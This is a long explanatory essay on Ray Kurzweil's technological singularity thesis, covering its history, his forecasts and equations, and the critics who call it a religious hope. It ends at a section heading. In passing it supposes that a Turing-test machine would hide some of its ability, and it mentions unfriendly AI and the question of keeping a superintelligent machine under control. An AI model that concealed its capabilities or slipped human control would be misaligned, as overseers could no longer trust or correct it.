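# Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity: the thesis, the doubts about it, and the charge that it is a religious hope

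## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast, and has such deep effects, that human life no longer resembles what it was before. In nearly every version of the idea, the cause is intelligence greater than ours, either in machines or in people who have merged with machines. The idea's best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, dates the singularity to about 2045 and expects people to survive it by merging with their machines.

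The word "singularity" is older than Kurzweil's use of it, and people have used it to mean several things. Some of these meanings are nearly independent, so someone can reject "the singularity" in one sense and still believe most of what someone else means by it.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In the memorial essay *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. They discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and how it was changing the way people live. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

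That one sentence is the whole record, and it does not mention machine intelligence. The famous phrase may be Ulam's own, because he doesn't put it in quotation marks, though he does use them in the sentence before for von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Later writers have read more into the remark than it supports. The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity, but Ulam reports only how things looked in one conversation. The remark was not obviously hopeful either, since Ulam also remembers that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely, and close. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis for a point around which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If they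 had that sense in mind, they were describing unpredictable behaviour rather than a curve that rises to infinity.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often omit that condition.

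Good's argument requires only that one machine cross one threshold, not that progress follow any trend, so it would work just as well in a century of slow progress. He thought the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and he wanted it soon because he believed that the survival of humanity depended on building one early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good ended his summary with a joke that man would probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

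Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, joined the word to the machine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits him with introducing the term in an opinion article of 1983, while noting Ulam's earlier sentence. What spread it was a talk that Vinge gave ten years later at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that people would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he gave four ways it might happen:

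- computers "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent minds;
- large networks do so, together with the people who use them;
- links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biology finds ways to improve the human brain.

He said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window is still open.

Vernor Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected a break. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals over many generations. Humans can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind running such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as they ran into "an opaque wall across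 the future" that kept moving closer.

Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's and Good's. Von Neumann, he thought, had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Good had foreseen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. The paper is much darker than its reputation. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, and admitted that he would rather watch these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He also described, more plainly than most later advocates, what would count against his thesis. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, or if nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, the performance curves would start to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would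 ever wake up.

### Three ideas under one name

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest core claim and a related, stronger one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict when particular inventions will arrive. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, which gives it a fixed doubling time. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years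 and about a million times larger after twenty. The stock example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. Most growth eventually meets a limit, and its graph is then an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a forecaster cannot tell from past growth alone whether there is a limit or how far off it is.

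In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating but expects no break. Chaisson tracks the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, and finds it rising ever faster from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He expects superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human level, to be the next step, but he sees no reason to think it more important than earlier steps in which complex systems emerged.

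The event horizon is Vinge's idea. For about a hundred thousand years human beings have been the cleverest things on the planet, and all progress has come out of human brains; once something cleverer exists, the future becomes different in kind. The strong version adds that to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that clever yourself, so that nobody can predict anything beyond its arrival. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play at its level. (You can still predict that it will beat you, which suggests that the strong version overshoots.)

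Someone can hold the horizon thesis without a view about speed. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and hosted a mailing-list discussion that followed. Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that the progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim requires progress to speed up or a machine to redesign itself. Vinge also believed in a rapid runaway, but he did not include it in the definition. This exasperated Hanson, who concluded in a message to the list, *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), that by the word Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

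The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and Yudkowsky holds it too. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, until the process produces minds vastly more powerful than ours.

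One can believe in the intelligence explosion and doubt the other claims about the singularity, as Yudkowsky does. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he thinks the world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is the reverse of acceleration. He does not think anyone can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, since AI is a software problem. The one threshold he cares about is when AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and there is no graph of progress towards it. He also rejects, at least by implication, the claim that nobody can foresee anything about what comes after, because he holds that hard work beforehand can make the outcome a good one, and such work would be pointless without some foresight. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in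 *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, likewise puts little weight on the historical pattern of accelerating growth, and says the book is not about "technological acceleration".

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, but the strong ones contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. This contradicts the horizon claim, because he is predicting what minds smarter than his own will do. It also contradicts the explosion claim, because machines that think at electronic speed should improve faster than the old curve. The objection applies to Kurzweil in particular, who extends his curves past the date at which he expects machines to overtake people.

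The term's different meanings still cause confusion. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a claim about acceleration, but people could mistake it for a claim about Good's explosion or Vinge's wall.

### What the careful versions share

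Eden reviewed the literature for Sapience Project, a London think tank, after several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject. He concluded that careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the twenty-first century share three parts: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration can be in any of several quantities, from computing power per dollar to economic output. Discontinuity, which includes Vinge's wall, means a turning point in history. Eden compares it to a black hole, where physical quantities become infinite or meaningless at the centre and nobody outside can see past the surrounding event horizon. Superintelligence means minds so far above ours that measures such as IQ lose their meaning.

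The formula is useful because it shows where people disagree. Chaisson, for instance, accepts two of the three parts but rejects discontinuity. One weakness is that Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a turning point that takes decades may be hard to distinguish from merely fast growth.

The term also covers two very different futures. In one, machines become superintelligent on their own, and accounts of it tend to be about danger. In the other, which is Kurzweil's, people become superintelligent by joining their biology to technology, and accounts tend to be about the end of disease and ageing. Vinge had considered that route too and thought it probably easier than building a mind from nothing, but he doubted that it was safe, writing that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

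None of this requires anything to become infinite. A mathematical singularity is a finite date at which the quantity in a growth model becomes infinite. Chalmers gives an example in which computers of human-level intelligence design faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. Because each generation works faster, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, when speed in the model reaches infinity. Physics would stop the real process before that. Chalmers therefore treats the infinite version as a very strict sense of the word and reserves "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. A discontinuity, meaning a break with the earlier course of history or of a trend, can also happen while every quantity stays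 finite.

### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil was an inventor long before he was known for his predictions. He was born in New York in 1948 to secular Jewish parents who had left Austria just before the war, and he met a range of faiths as a child through Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement with no fixed creed. At seventeen he appeared on national television and played a piano piece composed by a computer he had built. He went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 1974 he started a company that developed the first software able to recognise printed text in any normal font, and two years later he unveiled a machine that used it to read aloud to blind people. Stevie Wonder became an early customer, and a conversation with him led Kurzweil to build an electronic synthesizer that imitated acoustic instruments.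 A speech-recognition product followed in 1987. He received the National Medal of Technology in 1999. Google hired him in December 2012 with a one-sentence job description: "to bring natural language understanding to Google".

Besides starting companies, Kurzweil wrote books about the future of computing. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) combined a history of AI with forecasts. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made the forecasts part of a theory of biological and technical evolution. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave the dates he is best known for, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) reaffirmed both.

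The milestone he sets for 2029 resembles what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. "Matches" and "nearly all" are imprecise, and two forecasts of AGI can differ by decades because the forecasters set different tests. His hopes for 2045 place him within transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, who joined the movement as a young man, describes it as "fractious" and "quasi-utopian", and says its members share an expectation that accelerating technology will transform human life and human biology.

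Kurzweil's thesis has since been disputed on two points. The first is whether the acceleration of technical change, if granted, leads to a discontinuity or only to more change, and perhaps to the flat top of an S-curve. The second is whether belief in the singularity is religious. Several of the critics whom Eden surveys think it is, and mockers call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be caught up to heaven at the end of the age. When Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong, Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

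## What does Kurzweil claim, and why?

Kurzweil took up forecasting because an inventor's project takes years, and the market changes in the meantime. In a talk for the website Edge in about 2001, he compared inventing to surfing, because you have to catch the wave at the right time. He thought most inventors get their device to work but fail anyway, because the things it depends on are not yet in place. So he began to plot how fast computers, memory, communications and gene sequencing were improving, and to design for the world he expected in a few years. He later extended the plots by decades.

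### The law of accelerating returns

What he drew from the plots is the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, technology among them, speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the fullest short statement of it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution builds each stage with the best methods of the stage before. DNA gave early life a record of what had worked, and later evolution went faster because of it. Engineers now use computers to design computers.
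2. The process therefore speeds up, and its "returns" (speed, power, value for money) grow exponentially.
3. As a technology gives better value, people put more money and effort into it. This raises the growth rate itself, so doubling times shrink. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.
4. Any single method of solving a problem, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves exponentially until it has exhausted its potential.
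5. As a paradigm nears its limit, researchers look harder for a replacement, and a new paradigm takes over.
6. The S-curves join up, and the overall curve keeps climbing.

Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to technology because he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 1000 a major change of method took a century or two, and by 2001, he says, it took a few years. Other animals use tools, but only humans record each stage of technology and build the next one on it.

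A common objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two nearly unlimited resources. One is its own growing order, which gives each stage better tools. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but he thinks that limit is very far off. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue with an imaginary questioner, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a two-pound computer could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations per second, about 10¹⁶ times as many as all human brains together.

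The argument depends most on the fifth step, because the earlier steps do not guarantee that a successor will be ready when a paradigm runs out. Kurzweil expects one because this has already happened four times in computing, and because a visible limit puts pressure on researchers to get round it. But four cases are not many, and pressure to find a successor does not ensure that one exists.

### Two ways of looking ahead

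Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they take what he calls the "intuitive linear" view and expect the coming decades to bring change at the pace of the last few years. Any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so experience seems to confirm this view. His own "historical exponential" view takes the acceleration into account. He recalls a Nobel laureate saying on a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he thought that much progress would happen in 25 calendar years.

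Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. If that continues, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, compared with 20 or 25 in the twentieth century. Doubling every ten years gives only about 15,000, so the larger number presumably reflects his belief that the acceleration is itself speeding up. A "year of progress" is hard to define, though, because someone has to decide which inventions count as paradigm shifts.

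He likes to illustrate the point with the story of the inventor of chess, who asked his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor is only beginning to take notice. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, which put computers at the start of the second half of the board.

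Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict which company, product or technical standard will win, but he thinks the overall progress of technology can be forecast. He compares it to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is unpredictable while the pressure and temperature of the whole follow precise laws. The comparison shows that unpredictable parts can form a predictable whole. But physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of molecules, whereas nobody has derived the growth rate of computing from the behaviour of engineers, so Kurzweil has to rely on the smoothness of the past curves.

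### Five paradigms and six epochs

Computing is his main exhibit. Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers and plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy in each, allowing for inflation. The machines represent five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those behind the 1890 United States census;
- machines built from relays, which wartime codebreakers used;
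- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the television network CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
- separate transistors, as in the machines that supported the first space launches;
- integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and still keep the vacuum. Transistors worked in an entirely different way, but computing per dollar kept growing. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, because transistors would by then be only a few atoms wide, and he expected the growth to continue through another change of technology. His next technology, which he calls the sixth paradigm, is circuits built in three dimensions, as the brain is.

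He plotted the machines on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the line bent upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. This is the evidence for his third step. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described the same trend from memory. As a student at MIT, he had shared a computer that took up half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. He said a mobile phone was now a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar, and he expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years.

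In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil treats computing as one episode in a history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. In the first, physics and chemistry produce molecules that can hold information. In the second, DNA holds the design of living things. In the third, animals evolve brains, which store and process information themselves. The fourth begins with humans, who can build technology because they have both the reasoning and the thumbs for it, and who start to keep information outside their heads, on anything from papyrus to hard drives. In the fifth, humans merge with that technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the universe "wakes up" in this last epoch.

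Kurzweil says we are still in the fourth epoch and should reach the fifth in 2029. His scheme of six epochs adds little evidence to the plots, because he chose the epochs himself and two of them haven't happened. But it helps explain his confidence. He sees the merger with machines as the next step in a process that began with the big bang, and on that view it would be odd if the process stopped with us.

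### How he reaches 2029

To predict when AI will reach human level, Kurzweil first estimates how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using a round 10¹⁶, and he noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. This figure is for a simulation that does what each region of the brain does without copying every detail. In his 2005 book, he allows a thousand times as much, 10¹⁹, for a simulation that reproduces the detail inside individual neurons.

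The spread looks alarming, but Kurzweil points out that it matters less than one might expect. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years. (Ten years is still a lot for a forecast that names a single year.)

Next he estimates when that much computing will be cheap. In his 2001 model, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one brain in about 2023. In the 2005 dialogue he expected this by 2020, and expected supercomputers to reach that capacity around 2010. He has never claimed that hardware is enough, and he told the Edge audience that without the right software it is only an extremely fast calculator. He expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. He thought there would be usable models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, leading to human-level AI by the end of that decade.

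Kurzweil has described the 2029 milestone in several ways, some harder to reach than others. He usually describes it as passing the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much stricter than other versions. He thinks a machine that could pass would already outdo the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide some of its ability to be mistaken for a person. But in 2001 he had also counted artistic ability and moving about in the physical world as part of human-level intelligence, and a text conversation tests neither directly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes an even broader description, that AI will "do everything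 that any human being can do". A chatbot might pass the Turing test years before any machine fits that description.

Kurzweil expects machines to surpass human intelligence soon after they match it. Electronic circuits are millions of times faster than neurons, and machines can copy what they learn. A person who has learned French cannot transfer that knowledge directly to a friend, but an engineer can train a speech-recognition program for years and then copy the result to any number of computers in seconds.

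### How he reaches 2045

Kurzweil bases the singularity on a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructed from his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and that the world will spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which matches the computing power of the whole human race if there are ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.

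Kurzweil does not call this the singularity, because he thinks it will not yet have expanded our intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and one year's new machines to have a billion times the power of all human brains today. In the dialogue that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he said this would represent "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and set the date of the singularity at 2045.

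AI Impacts found it unclear why Kurzweil's threshold for transforming everything is a billion human races' worth of new computing each year rather than one. The calculation also counts only the computers built in a year, not all those in use, though this probably makes little difference. More seriously, Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially but doesn't measure how fast, or how much of it AI needs, so the software may not arrive along with the hardware.

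The calculation also depends heavily on the third step of his law. To grow from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing per dollar has to double 30 times, or about once every five months. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take 30 years, and the date would move into the 2060s. So someone can accept exponential growth in computing, and even Kurzweil's choice of threshold, without arriving at 2045.

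In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that growth will stay finite throughout the singularity, and that it will seem like a break only to people with present-day minds, who will no longer be able to follow what is happening. He expects people who enhance their minds to keep up.

### The route: brains, genes, nanobots and the cloud

Kurzweil's original plan for the software was to reverse-engineer the brain, working out its methods by taking it apart. He thought that researchers could start by scanning frozen brains one very thin slice at a time, and that by about 2030 they would be able to send billions of nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, through the capillaries of a living brain to record its connections from close up.

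He could point to some early results. The researcher Lloyd Watts had turned what was known about part of the brain's hearing system into software that could locate and identify sounds. A group in San Diego connected artificial neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same sort of stable pattern as an all-biological one.

Kurzweil thinks reverse-engineering the whole brain is manageable because the genome is short. It holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and he estimated in 2001 that the part needed to specify the brain's initial design would compress to about 100 million bytes. In the Edge talk he gave 23 million. Either way, the initial design would be no bigger than a common piece of office software. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from growth and experience. The genome's size limits how much information evolution had to specify,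 but it is weaker evidence of how long the reverse-engineering will take, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

The other technologies were to arrive in three overlapping waves, which he labels G, N and R. Genetics, or biotechnology, would peak in the 2010s and slow ageing by changing how genes act and growing new tissue from a patient's own cells. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s and bring medical nanobots and tabletop machines that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Robotics, by which he means human-level AI, would follow at the end of that decade. Each wave was also supposed to lengthen life, until people could live indefinitely.

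Kurzweil expects the waves to combine in the brain. Nanobots next to the neurons would first provide virtual reality by blocking the signals from the senses and supplying others. They would then add connections of their own. The machine part of a person's mind would keep doubling while the biological part stayed fixed, so it would predominate during the 2030s.

Kurzweil insists that the result will still be human, because machine intelligence grows out of human civilisation and because he defines humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. He thinks people who decline the nanobots will find the machines friendly and helpful, and will not notice that looking after them takes up only a tiny part of the machines' thinking. He doesn't expect the rich to keep the technology to themselves for long, because information technologies fall in price by about half every year. A new one starts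 out expensive and unreliable and ends up cheap and good. This took about ten years in 2005, and he expected it to take only two or three by 2025.

### What changed by 2024, and since

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps the law, the epochs and both dates. Kurzweil writes that progress is still on schedule and notes that forecasters' estimates have moved closer to his. In a 2018 survey, AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at about 2060, but by May 2022 the forecast on the website Metaculus matched his date of 2029, and it has at times been as early as 2026.

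Kurzweil's claim about growth has become more modest. In 2001 he stressed that the line on his chart was not straight and that computing per dollar was doubling every year. The chart that opens his 2024 book shows what he calls a roughly straight line on the logarithmic scale, and he now says each doubling takes about sixteen months. At that pace, the 30 doublings in his old calculation would take 40 years.

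Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has shrunk too. He used to predict that the computers produced that year would have a billion times the intelligence of the whole human race, while in the 2024 book people extend their minds "many millions-fold". The two numbers measure different things, since the new one compares an enhanced mind with its biological part, but the new number fits the slower growth. Kurzweil expects the machine part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link to the cloud arrives in the 2030s. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each, which leads from the early 2030s to about 2045.

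Kurzweil now describes the link differently, as a connection from the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to "virtual neurons" in the cloud (computers reached over a network). He still expects nanotechnology to make this possible, but now predicts that it will mature in the 2030s, a decade later than he predicted in 2005.

The largest change is that Kurzweil now expects the software to come mainly from neural networks rather than brain scanning. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964 and seeing the Perceptron, a single-layer network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would fix this, but he died in 1971 without having tested the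 idea. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that single-layer networks could not solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Neural networks came back in the 2010s, when there was enough cheap computing and data to train networks with many layers. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

This history helps him in one respect, since it is a case in which cheaper hardware did turn an old idea into working software, as he had always said it would. It is awkward in another. The breakthrough did not wait for the complete models of the brain that he had expected to need. (He had left himself some room here. In 2001 he also proposed training large neural networks and having them read all the world's literature, which is not far from how companies now build language models.)

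Kurzweil has held his position since the book came out. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by 2029 for both human-level intelligence and AGI in an interview with the Guardian. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian account of his ideas, adds that he expects convincing digital copies of particular people, built from their messages, photographs and videos, by the end of this decade. He calls such a copy "You 2".

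The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quotes Kurzweil at length in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), whose title announces the exact date of the end of humanity. He says that medicine will solve ageing in the next five to ten years, and that AI will do any human job better and faster than we do. But the sentence in which he dates the singularity is translated from his 2005 statement, so the article is a poor guide to what he has said recently. In September 2026 the Hungarian site ma.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), that he still holds to his dates of 2029 and 2045, and that he thinks a universal basic income will matter more as AI takes over human work.

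### The dangers, and the dispute with Bill Joy

Kurzweil is optimistic about these technologies even though he thinks they are dangerous. In 2001 he warned that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He argues that nanobots would have to copy themselves to be numerous enough to be useful, and that if the mechanism for stopping the copying failed, they could threaten everything on earth, much as a cancer threatens a body. Governments or extremists could also put undetectable nanobots into a water supply to watch people or even control their thoughts, and hackers could attack the software running in people's brains.

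Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered the same prospects and drew the opposite conclusion. According to Kurzweil, Joy recalled the plagues of past centuries in his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* and warned that engineered pathogens and runaway nanobots could bring them back. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant giving up dangerous technologies. Event organisers used to pair the two men as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil says he usually ended up defending Joy's view that such technologies were feasible. The Nobel laureate was dismissing Joy's concerns when he put self-replicating nanotechnology a hundred years away.

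They disagree about the remedy. Kurzweil accepts relinquishment "at the right level" and asks what that level is. He thinks giving up all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted, is neither desirable nor possible. Giving up one whole field, such as nanotechnology, seems to him nearly as hopeless, because miniaturisation leads to nanotechnology and thousands of separate projects are taking small, sensible steps towards it. He says a company that stopped, such as Joy's own Sun Microsystems, would go out of business. He also objects on moral grounds, since he does not see how anyone could tell the millions of people with cancer that research must end because a terrorist might misuse it. And he thinks a ban would increase the danger by driving the work underground and leaving responsible scientists without the tools to build defences.

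Competition is a good argument against the idea that one company could stop alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds everyone. Kurzweil himself praises one such agreement, the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists drew up for their own research. He wants similar ethical standards for nanotechnology and suggests that manufacturers could do without self-replication. That is a narrow kind of relinquishment, so he and Joy disagree more about how much to give up than about whether to give anything up.

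No guideline would prevent deliberate misuse, so Kurzweil relies on defence against it. He testified to the United States Congress in favour of a crash programme, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, that could sequence a new virus and quickly produce a treatment. He proposes an immune system of friendly nanobots to fight hostile ones, though the friendly ones would also have to self-replicate. He offers much less against hostile AI. When an imaginary questioner asks what would protect us, he answers that it would have to be a more intelligent AI. The questioner asks what happens if that AI is unfriendly too, and Kurzweil replies that the more advanced civilisation always wins and refers the questioner to a chapter of the book. That reply offers no reassurance if the unfriendly AI is the more advanced one.

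By 2024 he wrote that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question", though he still thought the dangers were manageable. His main reason for not fearing a contest between people and AI is that he expects them to merge, with AI becoming an extension of the people who use it. But he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the link to the brain only in the 2030s, so for some years the machines would be at least our equals and not yet part of us.

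## Does accelerating growth end in a discontinuity?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but later writes that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", because growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. Both statements can be true if the curve is smooth and the break is in people's experience of it. But then Kurzweil needs more than acceleration to explain the break.

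In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term. He remarked that few people, if any, find the last one plausible, which is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. He also thought the word "singularity" had misled readers into assuming that the idea needs an infinity and so dismissing it as unphysical. The equations are still useful because they show which assumptions lead to which kind of growth.

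### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil set out his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. It has three variables: V, the speed of computing that a given sum of money buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; and t, time. In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

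V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge always grows in proportion to how much there is, so the solution is a plain exponential:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil thinks the first assumption is too cautious, if anything, because innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit, a better way of wiring it and a better algorithm each multiply performance by a separate factor.

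A plain exponential has a fixed doubling time, though, and in Kurzweil's data the doubling time fell from three years to one. To reproduce this he brings in money. Let N be the resources that people spend on computing, and suppose these grow exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The exponent itself now grows exponentially, which is what "double exponential" means.

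If spending is constant, c₄ is zero and the term e^(c₄t) becomes 1. The equation is then dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃W, which gives plain exponential growth again. So in Kurzweil's model, computers that help design better computers produce only exponential growth, and all of the extra acceleration comes from rising budgets. Computing can't take up more than the whole economy, so in the long run N can't grow faster than the economy.

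The model also predicts more acceleration than Kurzweil found. Its growth rate is proportional to spending, N, so tripling spending would cut the doubling time from three years to one. Kurzweil put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, far more than three times what anyone spent on calculating machines before the Second World War. The natural fix is to let each dollar buy less progress as the easy ideas run out, but the model holds c₂ constant.

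Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his historical machines. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys are

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, a little over fourteen months in 2000, eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100. The curve gets steeper every year but never becomes vertical. By about 2078, however, the formula has $1,000 buying 10⁴² calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's own estimate of the physical limit for a two-pound computer. In 2001 he expected such limits to matter only after the end of this century.

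### The knee that moves

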